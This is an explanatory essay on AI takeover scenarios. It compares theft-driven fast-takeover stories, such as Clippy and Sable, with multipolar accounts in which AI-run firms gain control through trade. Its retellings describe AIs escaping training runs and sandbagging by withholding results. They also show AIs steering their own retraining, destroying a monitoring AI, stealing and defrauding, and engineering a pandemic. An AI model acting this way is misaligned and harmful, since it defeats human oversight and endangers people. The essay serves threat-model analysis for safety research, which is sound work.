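# Why Fast-Takeover and Multipolar Accounts of AI Catastrophe Describe Different Economic Routes

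## Two kinds of takeover story and the terms for comparing them

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems, instead of people, make the decisions that matter most for the future and pursue goals that people would not endorse. Because no takeover has happened, researchers who take the possibility seriously reason about it largely through scenarios. These are concrete stories that start in a world close to the present and follow one AI system, or a society full of them, to a bad end, often human extinction.

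Takeover scenarios differ in how quickly AI improves, how many powerful systems there are, and how those systems gain control of resources. An AI system needs computers to run on, and most plans for gaining power also need money, factories or human helpers. In some scenarios the AI steals these resources, while in others it earns them by selling people things they want.

In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI gets its money by theft. An experimental system at a fictional technology company escapes its training run over an ordinary internet connection. Within days it is searching the code of a new cryptocurrency, where it finds an arithmetic flaw that lets it create coins undetected. It sells them, launders the proceeds and rents all the cloud computing it can reach. Traders spot the suspicious sales and work out the flaw by Saturday,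 but the AI has already cashed out. By Sunday, still unknown to anyone, it is spending its several hundred million dollars at a rate of $50 million an hour.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a very different story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Firms that are slow to use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robot-built goods. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced almost all of their staff, who leave with generous retirement packages. Prices fall and customers are pleased. By the time people agree that these firms, which Critch calls the Production Web, are working against human survival, the factories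 are too well defended and too necessary for anyone to shut down. The firms never rob anyone in the story, but they go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

These two stories differ in several ways. In the first, a single AI schemes in secret, and the story takes a week. The second takes years and involves many firms, with AI systems working in the open and no evident plan. Any of these differences might explain why the first story involves theft and the second involves trade, so we need terms for considering each difference separately.

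### What the terms mean

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, 2021), a careful early comparison of such stories, defines a takeover as any scenario in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition doesn't require violence, crime, or a moment when control changes hands, so it covers both the Production Web and the thief in Branwen's story.

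A **decisive strategic advantage** is a narrower idea. It means a lead large enough for one actor, such as an AI system, a company or a state, to dominate the rest of the world. A lone AI must gain this lead at some point to take over, but people can lose control to many AI-run firms together even if no single firm comes close to dominating the others.

*AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that even AI systems of roughly human ability could take over if they came to outnumber people, held more resources and coordinated against them. On this view, the economic part of the story matters more when the AI systems have less of an advantage in ability, because they must rely more on numbers and resources.

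**Takeoff speed** describes how AI ability grows. Clarke and Martin call a scenario fast if ability jumps over a very short period, much faster than past progress would suggest, and slow if it rises step by step. In one of their slow scenarios, AI progress is much faster than it is today, but it still counts as slow because there is no sudden jump.

**Polarity** is the number of dominant powers. A unipolar world has one dominant AI or AI-backed power, and a multipolar world has several. Many copies of an AI following one plan count as one power. The best-known recent takeover story is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI named Sable runs as many copies on company networks around the world, and one hidden copy coordinates the rest, which makes the story unipolar.

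**Agency** means having goals and carrying out long plans to reach them. Clarke and Martin say that the scenarios they compare do not differ in agency.

### Fast does not mean single

Critch separates speed from polarity in a two-by-two table, whereas popular accounts tend to assume that a sudden jump in ability must produce one all-powerful machine. He leaves the unipolar column empty because he is writing about multipolar scenarios, but other writers' stories easily fit there.

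| | One dominant power | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Production Web |
| **Fast takeoff** | *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | Flash economy, flash war |

The slow unipolar entry is a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Many AI systems are working across the economy when one of them buys more computing hardware and puts more effort into improving itself. It pulls ahead and eventually defeats all opposition. The world is multipolar for most of the scenario and unipolar at the end, so the scenario's place in the table depends on which stage is used to classify it.

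The fast multipolar entries come from Critch. In his flash economy story, a company releases free software for automated bargaining, and developers use it to launch decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are businesses that run on code and collect their share in digital currency. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and in the second year three of them divide the Earth between them to avoid a fight. This happens at roughly the pace of a fast-takeover story, but the DAOs gain power mostly by making deals.

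In Critch's flash war, two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, each with orders for all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. This catastrophe is fast and involves two powers, but nobody acquires anything, which shows that some AI catastrophes involve no economics.

### Five economic routes

An **economic route** is the way an AI system, or a group of them, comes to control money, computers, factories or other resources. A route is lawful when the AI gains resources through acts the law allows, such as selling, investing and contracting, and does so through a legally recognised owner or company. It is illicit when the AI relies on theft, fraud, extortion or breaking into computers. Takeover stories describe five routes, some of which can involve both lawful and illicit acts.

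A capable enough AI could bypass the economy. Late in the Sable story, after the AI has learned to rewrite itself, it takes about a week to develop microscopic factories that copy themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, perhaps doubling every hour. An AI that can do this has little need for money. On their book's companion website, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they could have reached this stage almost at once by having Sable's maker tell it to improve itself as much as possible. In that version the AI would still need computers, but its maker would supply them. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a slower path because a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers, and because they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have.

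**Theft and fraud.** Branwen's AI takes this route, and so does Sable when it first needs computers of its own. In SuperSummary's account, Sable acquires 2,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverting capacity from other people's server farms. Diverting capacity takes no money, because the AI uses the machines directly. The open-ended list fits Yudkowsky and Soares's stated purpose, which is to illustrate a range of methods rather than forecast which one an AI would use, so readers should put less weight on any particular crime in the story.

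An AI can take the illicit route without being in hiding. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose owner gives it cryptocurrency, permission to trade and an instruction to increase its holdings. The agent might follow the instruction by launching a pyramid scheme through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that executes a deal automatically, and the technology could make the scheme hard to dismantle.

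**Quick earnings by a hidden AI.** Copies of Sable's smaller successor also take jobs as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video to pass the interviews. SuperSummary calls this income legitimate, which is true in the sense that selling work is legal and the client receives the work. The problem is that the seller is an AI system acting for itself. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, explains in *Should AIs be people too* that a corporation's "thin" legal personhood consists chiefly of being able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI system acting for itself cannot rely on any of these abilities. The law firm Jones Walker, discussing a paper by Gervais and Nay, describes the alternative, in which AI systems are not legal persons but the law can attribute their conduct to the people or institutions that develop, deploy or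 use them.

Contract law works similarly. According to Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a United States statute prevents anyone from voiding a contract solely because software formed it, as long as the software's act is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. An AI agent working for a company easily meets that condition. An escaped AI has no such person behind it, or only an invented one, so its freelance contract depends on a false name. This is a lawful kind of earning, but it still falls outside the lawful route, which requires a recognised owner. A human accomplice who signs for the AI might fix this, and Sable does recruit people as fronts.

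**Open competition by AI-run firms.** The firms in the Production Web already have legal standing because they existed before the software took them over. They have property, contracts and boards of directors, and they make every sale as legal persons. Critch adds that the law would struggle to find fault with them. Competition law, as he describes it, is concerned with whether consumers are worse off, and these firms flood consumers with cheap goods. Competitive pressure drives the process, since firms that hold back from AI are at a disadvantage when their rivals do not.

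**Control handed over by humans.** In the first part of *What Failure Looks Like*, a pair of scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, people deploy AI systems more and more widely to enforce the law and to run companies, factories and supply chains. The systems pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes or more human wealth on paper, and they get better at hitting those targets without delivering what the targets were meant to represent. Humans may keep their ownership, but they gradually hand over the decisions, and Clarke and Martin find no discrete point at which the loss of control becomes irreversible.

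On this route, people hand control to a system that serves them, whereas a firm in open competition wins resources from its rivals. In practice the two routes occur together. In Critch's story, managers first let the software direct their staff, and their firms then outcompete others.

Sable also mixes routes, with theft at the start, freelance pay in the middle and self-copying factories at the end. Labelling a whole story "theft" or "trade" can therefore mislead. It is more useful to ask which route brought the AI to the point where people could no longer stop it, because an AI that steals its first few processors and then grows rich by honest trade poses a different problem from one that steals throughout.

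### How Clarke and Martin sorted the scenarios

Clarke and Martin tried to reduce the confusion among seven prominent scenarios and found that three variables were enough to tell them apart: speed, the number of systems that take over, and the type of misalignment (outer or inner). Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. In outer misalignment, the system faithfully learns the objective that developers use in training, but that objective is a poor stand-in for what people want. In inner misalignment, the system comes out of training with some other goal, whether or not the objective was a good one.

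| Scenario | Speed | Systems that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-in-a-box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer, mild |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer, worse |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, worse still |
| What Failure Looks Like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner |
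| Soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Either |

In the classic "brain-in-a-box" story, a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. Grades of outer misalignment measure how far the training objective strays from what people want. In part 1 of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, the objectives are imperfect measures of things people do want. In his later *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, systems learn to make the world look good to human judges and eventually seize the sensors. In the Production Web, firms maximise output and ignore human approval. In part 2 of *What Failure Looks Like*, systems acquire unintended goals, behave obediently while weak, and take control during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack.

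Researchers have taken both kinds of story seriously. In a 2021 survey by Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett, AI safety and governance researchers assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among its possible forms. On average they gave 16% to the single superintelligence, 18% to part 1 of *What Failure Looks Like* and 16% to part 2, with the rest going to war, misuse and other scenarios. The survey is five years old and predates today's AI agents, so it is better evidence of how researchers divided their concern than of how likely each scenario is.

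Clarke and Martin's three variables do not include the economic route, and neither does their longer list of features worth considering, which includes competitive pressure, how and when a takeover becomes irreversible, and whether the AI systems cooperate or fight. Martin's follow-up post on the scenarios' hidden assumptions comes closer to the subject, but a scenario's place in the original classification does not show which economic route it takes. Branwen's thief and a superintelligence that builds its own microscopic factories are both single systems in a fast takeoff, but only the thief needs money. The flash economy is a fast scenario and the Production Web is a slow one, but in both the machines get rich by trade.

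## Money and theft in fast-takeover stories

In Branwen's fast-takeover story, the AI steals what it needs. That description fits three other well-known texts less well: a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The four texts can be compared on what the AI starts with, where its first money comes from, what the money buys, which laws the AI breaks, and how long the takeover takes.

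### The four texts

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, sketches how an AI might get from an internet connection to control of the physical world. The AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails its designs to commercial laboratories that make and ship molecules to order, and it finds a person who will receive the packages and mix the contents. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that can take instructions. That machine builds better ones, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. Yudkowsky guesses that all this might take a week, and adds that he is describing only the plan he could think of himself. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would have about 19,500 years of thinking time in that week to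 find a better one.

Bostrom's account is more general. Chapter 6 of his book divides a takeover into four phases, which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 8*. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. In the second, the AI does most of that work on its own, and its ability grows explosively. The third is covert preparation, in which the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes human control if necessary. In the fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that nobody can oppose it.

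None of these phases is about getting rich. Money appears in Bostrom's list of six "superpowers", the skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. He counts a skill as a superpower only if the AI is far better at it than the rest of civilisation.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
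| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

An AI wouldn't need all six at the start. One that was very good at AI research, for example, could use that skill to build the social skills it lacked.

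The AI in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* has a motive and a reason to hurry. During training it reads an old web page about an AI nicknamed Clippy, which seems safe at first and then turns on people to make paperclips. The page matches its own situation closely enough that it begins to suspect it is Clippy, and it behaves more like Clippy as the suspicion grows. It wants to set its own training reward as high as possible and to make sure nobody can ever interrupt the computers that do so.

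Clippy escapes at night, while the researcher who started the training run is asleep, and then has to decide how fast to move. If nobody has noticed, its best chance is to work quietly for years or even decades. But only one copy of it exists, so if someone has noticed, the next attack could destroy it. Clippy is almost certain that it escaped unnoticed but chooses speed anyway, which Branwen calls an understandable mistake. Within days its copies are running on a billion computers, and within a month it is using nanomachines to destroy humanity.

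Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable more time. In SuperSummary's account, the fictional company Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematical problems. During the night, Sable concludes that it could accomplish more without its constraints. It solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an open question about prime numbers, because it would attract too much attention. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes this passage from the book in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable also shapes its answers so that the next round of training will pass its plan on to later copies. Days later, Galvanic releases it to corporate customers. Sable then gathers resources for months, causes a pandemic that leaves people dependent on machines, and becomes a superintelligence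 three years after leaving the laboratory.

### What the AIs start with

None of the four texts gives the AI money at the start, but the AIs in the two full stories begin with plenty of computing power. Clippy trains on a cluster of 4,096 specialised chips. It has live internet access because its makers want it to learn from as many real websites as possible. Nobody is watching closely, because the researcher has kept the run just small enough to avoid an international agreement on large training runs, which would have required a month's notice and approval from an ethics board.

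Once Clippy escapes, it loses nearly all of this. It runs on a single rented machine, as slowly as it would on a laptop, and its first crimes are attempts to get more computing power. Sable loses less, because its copies keep working on customers' networks, but the one copy that runs without supervision has only 2,000 GPUs, one per cent of what Galvanic gave Sable for a single night. In both stories the AI needs to steal because it loses resources when it leaves its makers.

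Yudkowsky's AI starts with only its intelligence and an internet connection, which made sense given the debates of the time. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten recalls people objecting, around 2005, that nobody would be stupid enough to let an AI use the internet or work with a factory. Anyone describing a takeover had to show how an AI could get from a text connection to the physical world, and the protein orders are one answer. The reviewer thinks the old objections are now laughable, since investors will compete to build automated factories.

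Bostrom's seed AI escapes only if it needs to, so it might spend the whole covert phase in its makers' laboratory, using their computers without paying for anything.

### Where the first money comes from

Yudkowsky never explains how his AI would get money. It would need enough for laboratory fees, couriers and perhaps the person who mixes the contents of the packages, but he treats these as details. The reason is clear from an argument near the start of the draft, Yudkowsky (2006). He thinks people who call intelligence no match for money are talking "as if mice used money". Humans had no great natural advantages in teeth or claws, but they beat stronger animals by inventing new ways to compete. Money is a product of that same intelligence. An AI far smarter than humans could invent its own ways to win and would have no reason to outspend anyone.

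This argument works better for the end of the story than for the beginning. Before it has nanotechnology, the AI has to buy from human businesses and find a human helper. It needs very little money because Yudkowsky assumes its designs work almost at once. If it had to run hundreds of experiments first, it would need far more paid laboratory time.

Clippy needs a lot of money immediately. The cryptocurrency it defrauds is worth a few billion dollars in total, and Clippy adds more than 20% to the supply of coins, which is roughly consistent with the several hundred million dollars it has available by Sunday. Branwen jokes at the victims' expense by making the arithmetic flaw in the code deliberate. The currency's designers had hidden it so that they could rob their own investors later, but Clippy exploits it first. The researcher who launched the training run had also been dabbling in cryptocurrency,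 and his holdings fall to zero.

When the money begins to run out, Clippy steals another half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency by tricking employees of a games company. It knows this is dangerous, but it expects the company not to notice for a week, and by then it won't matter.

Sable gets its first GPUs through some mix of the crimes described earlier. It also breaks into Galvanic and replaces the company's next product, a smaller model called Sable-mini, with a version of its own design. This crime brings in no money itself, but Sable's later income depends on it. Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public, and over the next two months, according to SuperSummary, some copies scam vulnerable people while others do the paid freelance work mentioned earlier. Because Galvanic has unknowingly distributed these copies, Sable spends much less than it would if it rented computers to run them.

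Bostrom lists hacking as a way for an AI to steal money and economic productivity as a way to make it. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* gives no sign that he expects an AI to prefer one to the other.

### What the money buys

In Branwen's story, Clippy spends stolen money on ordinary purchases. It rents computing from cloud companies and their resellers at the going rate. It gets past their identity checks with stolen credentials, some of which it buys from people willing to compromise their own accounts. Cloud companies also limit how much a new customer can rent without talking to a salesperson, so Clippy joins video calls with a computer-generated face. The salespeople suspect nothing because everyone has worked remotely for years.

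These purchases increase Clippy's computing power more than a hundredfold. It uses the extra capacity to search software for weaknesses and finds one in an operating system that runs on a vast number of devices. It quietly takes over the billion most useful of them, which increases its computing power more than ten-thousandfold. It can then ignore the cost of hardware and electricity, because the owners of the devices are paying. Money has mattered for about three days. At the rate Clippy spends it, the money would last less than a day anyway.

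Branwen's AI steals cryptocurrency to become good enough at hacking that it can stop using money. A summary that mentions only this theft leaves out the larger one, the theft of the computers themselves.

Sable has to buy things that are harder to steal over the internet. It bribes researchers, funds questionable laboratories abroad, and uses a human intermediary to install advanced robots in a remote barn. It also promotes robotics research and laboratory automation, so that other people will pay to develop equipment it can use later. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI could get its laboratory work done by email. Sable, in his 2025 book with Soares, spends months getting access to laboratories and still needs human workers long after that. The newer story needs more plot, but it is more realistic about how much the physical work would cost.

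Sable makes its largest gain in the story without paying for it. It causes a pandemic that gives people many kinds of cancer at once. Sable-mini can propose a cure for each patient after an hour's analysis, so people devote every GPU in the world to running it. Nobody resists automation any longer because so many workers have died, and factories begin making humanoid robots to replace them. The people who hand over the computers act lawfully and for good reasons, but Sable committed mass murder to put them in that position. Of the five economic routes, this is the one in which humans hand over control, although people usually remember the story for its crimes.

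In these stories, the AI uses money to reach a technology that makes money unnecessary. Yudkowsky calls this technology "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to change the physical world very quickly on a large scale. He argues that an AI with nanotechnology would not need blackmail or subtle economic coercion. Sable and Clippy reach the same point, though Sable takes three years.

### Secrecy, crime and time

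| | Starts with | First money | What it buys | Laws it breaks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky (2008)** | An internet connection | Unexplained, and very little | Laboratory orders, couriers, perhaps a helper | Possibly none before the final stage | About a week to nanotechnology |
| **Bostrom, chapter 6** | The ability to improve itself | Theft or honest earnings | Whatever the plan requires | Depends on the route | No set length |
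| **Branwen's Clippy** | A training cluster and live web access | Cryptocurrency fraud | Cloud computing | Computer crime, fraud, money laundering, identity theft, blackmail | Days to a billion computers, a month to the end |
| **Sable** | 200,000 GPUs for a night, then customers' networks | Theft, fraud, blackmail, or none if it diverts computers | Researchers, laboratories, robots | Computer crime, fraud, bribery, sabotage, mass murder | Three years to superintelligence |

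Every AI in the table works in secret for a time, but in different ways. Bostrom's AI hides its intentions, and may do so while its makers watch it every day. Yudkowsky's AI barely has to hide, because its orders look like anyone else's and its plan is over before people could respond. Traders notice Clippy's cryptocurrency fraud within a day, so Clippy can hide only that it is responsible, which it does until someone takes apart one of its copies on Wednesday.

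On Monday, a powerful government AI detects strange patterns in the markets and on social media and warns its operators to shut things down. The operators rerun the analysis to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy uses the delay to destroy the government AI with hijacked drones. Clippy's thefts and attacks cause the strange patterns, so the crimes that let it move quickly also nearly get it caught.

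Sable commits crimes for much longer and hides them better. When the pandemic begins, the authorities arrest a researcher who says his AI suggested the experiment, but his computer's logs contain repeated warnings against it from an open-source model. Sable also sabotages rival AI companies by spoiling their training runs and introducing tiny flaws into their chips, both of which could pass for bad luck.

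Yudkowsky complains in the 2006 draft that storytellers say what the future will be but not how it depends on the starting conditions, because explaining that would lose the audience. The table allows a small attempt to trace that dependence. The time an AI has may not explain whether it steals. Clippy has a few days and only steals, while Sable has months and also earns, but Yudkowsky's own AI is as fast as Clippy and might simply pay its bills.

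The time available and the amount of money needed together better explain why some of these AIs steal. An AI that needs only some laboratory fees could earn them honestly in an afternoon. Clippy needs hundreds of millions of dollars by the weekend, which is more than a newcomer could earn honestly in that time. Two stories and a sketch are too few to establish a pattern, and their writers all knew what ending they wanted. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the fiction, because an AI that urgently needs a lot of money has a stronger incentive to steal than one that can wait.

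### How much of this is really about theft

Clippy, the AI in Branwen's story, considers earning money honestly but chooses theft. It could set up an outsourcing company or trade shares, but these "take time", and each moment of delay reduces its reward and leaves it open to destruction. It doesn't doubt that it would succeed in business, and it has no objection to obeying the law. It is in a hurry because it earlier feared that someone might have noticed its escape. If it had been sure that nobody had, its own reasoning would have favoured working quietly for years, and honest work would have been a sensible way to pay for them.

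The other texts present lawful and unlawful methods together, with little distinction between them. Yudkowsky suggests that his AI's human helper might be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". Bostrom puts earning and hacking in the same list, and Sable's copies cheat some people while doing honest work for others. These AIs are all indifferent to the law, with no preference for crime, and will obey it whenever that is the easiest way to get what they want.

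In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky describes the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, in which someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning doesn't explain why the superintelligence would want to bake one. Similarly, an AI that is a superb hacker could steal any amount of money, but whether it would do so depends on what it wants, how soon it wants it, and what other options it has.

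For an AI that needs to stay hidden, earning money legally has a problem that theft doesn't, because a business attracts more attention the more it succeeds. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined an AI that only trades shares and ends up with trillions of dollars, which its owners could then spend on building more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before letting one actor become so dominant, and that people would go back to signing paper contracts on the trading floor. This reply assumes that everyone could see who was winning. An AI that traded through thousands of separate accounts might hide its success for much longer, but it would need thousands of false identities, which would mean breaking the law.

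Another participant in the discussion asked whether the trader was more worrying than an AI that ran a shipping company with self-driving trucks, ships and planes, since both would be businesses that made money for the AI to use. The reply was that the shipping company might be worse because it would already know how to operate in the physical world. A shipping company can also grow very large without alarming anyone, as long as it delivers on time.

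## Trade and AI-run companies in multipolar stories

Multipolar stories contain many businesses like that shipping company, which grow large by delivering what customers pay for. Four texts have enough detail to compare with the fast-takeover stories: an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Part I of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, the slow versions of Critch's Production Web, and a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". As with Clippy and Sable, it helps to ask what the AI systems start with, where their first money comes from, what it buys, which laws they break, and how long the takeover takes.

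### How people lose control

The oldest of the four is *Ascended Economy?*, which Alexander posted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2016. He describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the human race, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a big yacht, and the mother who buys the car wants to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a program that searches for better designs, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with an algorithm. Each change makes business sense. Later an algorithm-run fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing, building mines and perhaps reaching other planets, while serving no human purpose.

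Alexander can't see how the loop in his own story would start, except by accident. In that loop, a company that makes mining robots out of steel could trade forever with a company that uses mining robots to produce steel, and neither would need a human customer. But the first companies have to sell to people, and later companies sell to those companies, so all of them serve human demand directly or indirectly. Every chain of owners should also end in human shareholders. His best guess at how this could fail is that small errors add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human buyer, and each layer serves the next one slightly wrongly, the mine could end up serving nobody. His only example of an accidental loop, two bidding programs that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, falls far short of a self-sustaining steel industry.

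In Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano explains how those errors might arise. Machine learning finds what works by trying many things, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to measure whether an argument persuaded someone than whether it helped them work out the truth, so the systems in his story hit their targets without delivering what people wanted. In one example, police reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while, people notice such problems and correct the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them to systems that optimize for another measurable target.

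Critch's Production Web begins with management software and firms that trade mainly with one another. In version 1a of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, people then lose control in these steps:

1. Firms that can build almost anything with robots join the web. They need only materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity, so the web can supply itself.
2. One firm turns the management software into an engineering assistant, which can write upgrades for the management software.
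3. The firms make deals faster than banks can process the payments, so they switch to digital currencies.
4. Auditors lose their paper trail, and regulators can't work out how the firms produce so much so cheaply.
5. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.
6. Once the firms no longer need to appease anyone, less and less of what they do benefits people. Gradually they use up the land, water and oxygen that people need.

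Version 1b changes the order, so that software replaces engineers before managers. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch varies the details to show that the outcome doesn't depend on who takes each step. He calls this kind of process agent-agnostic.

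Unlike the other accounts, which are stories, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but mostly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money mainly because someone needs your work. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, most people lose their income, and businesses lose their reason to produce what those people want.

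### Starting with money

Clippy and Sable have to find their own resources after they leave the laboratory. In the multipolar stories, the AI systems work inside companies that people founded and that already have customers, bank accounts and credit, so their first money comes from existing revenue. Even Alexander's fully automated investment funds start with savings from people who hope that a fund with no managers to pay will outperform Wall Street.

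Alexander describes one company that starts from almost nothing. In the example, a government bans Uber, and a programmer responds by releasing a ride-hailing app that takes payment in Bitcoin. The app could take a small cut of each fare and offer it to anyone who supplied the computing power to run it. The police could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service they would have to arrest every driver and passenger. The app is on the illicit route because it defies a ban and has no legally recognised owner, even though it sells an honest service to willing customers.

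In the other cases, the human owners can no longer use the legal rights they still hold. In Christiano's story, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to spend the profits on changing the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Alexander points out that an instruction to maximise shareholder value doesn't require a company to keep its shareholders alive. The company might even accept the death of all its human investors if other automated companies would buy the shares.

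Kulveit and colleagues examine where money goes as AI systems take over more work. Firms have ordinary reasons to prefer AI systems, which they can copy and run around the clock. Employers of humans must also deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems come with few equivalent costs. Expectations can reinforce the shift to AI. If students think machines will soon do accounting, they have less reason to train as accountants, and firms have less reason to train them. The resulting shortage of accountants makes the machines more necessary.

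In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone who judged the danger by wages could therefore be reassured for years, during the period when it was easiest to act.

### What the profits buy

The firms spend most of their money on ordinary things, such as robots, factories, raw materials and each other's products. Each purchase makes the next round of production cheaper and leaves the buyer less dependent on people. The Production Web eventually stops needing human customers by serving them, whereas Clippy spends stolen money to reach the point where it no longer needs money.

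Firms can also buy political influence, and Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how. They describe similar ways in which economies, cultures and states stop needing people.

Until now, beliefs and customs have spread only when people adopted them, and a belief that severely harmed its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss songs, news and political ideas could keep a harmful ideology going without many human followers. States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers and police, and a soldier can refuse an order. A government that taxes AI companies and runs automated security forces needs its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to the public. But even an oil state needs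 human police, so the AI case is worse.

When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, their influence over the other two weakens as well. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did with theirs for decades, and the friendlier laws and attitudes then help it earn more. Remedies can backfire. If a government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their work. If citizens ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, they give it more power over what they see and hear.

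No AI system has to plan any of this. Each firm, agency or person adopts AI for its immediate benefits, and every system involved may be doing what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues think this makes the problem different from an AI breaking free, because people could lose their influence even if developers made every system obedient.

Multipolar stories distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run firms might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until food became unaffordable, while entertainment and mood-altering drugs stayed cheap. People could go hungry without anyone stealing from them, because it is legal to outbid others for farmland. Of the ways AI kills people in these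 stories, this one best fits the lawful route.

### Cheap goods as a legal defence

Unlike Clippy and Sable, which hide from the authorities, the Production Web operates in the open and is protected because its critics have trouble identifying a crime.

Competition law protects consumers through what Critch calls the consumer welfare standard. It works well against a monopoly that overcharges, because a court can see the harm. The Production Web's customers have no obvious loss to show a judge, so Critch concludes that it would be difficult or impossible to make a case for liability or harm.

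The cheap goods also affect politics. In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the web down. Officials find that this would mean a civil war against the firms and the people who now need them to survive, so they do nothing. By this stage a legal case would hardly matter, because no government could enforce the verdict.

Critch's legal argument is too broad. The consumer welfare standard guides competition cases, but other laws deal with pollution and water use, and company directors have duties to shareholders. A firm that drained a region's drinking water could face a lawsuit however cheap its products were. The story still works because the firms benefit their customers while courts could still stop them, and exhaust the land and water only after nobody can. This order of events is the weakest part of the story, because dozens of industries would have to grow enormously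 without doing enough visible damage to provoke a serious legal response.

Alexander doubts that better rules would restrain very capable companies. If Brazil banned paving over the Amazon, a superintelligent company that wanted to pave it would look for a loophole, and a company far cleverer than the lawmakers would find one. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems may increasingly draft and interpret laws, and perhaps decide cases. Citizens might then have to follow rules they couldn't understand without an AI system's help. If the same kinds of system write the rules and profit from them, a company's compliance with the law is weak evidence that its conduct is acceptable.

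Alexander also suggests that once AI-run companies are as intelligent as people, they might agree on a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth. He hopes that it might forbid killing all humans, but he doesn't claim to know whether it would.

### Extortion, theft and armed force

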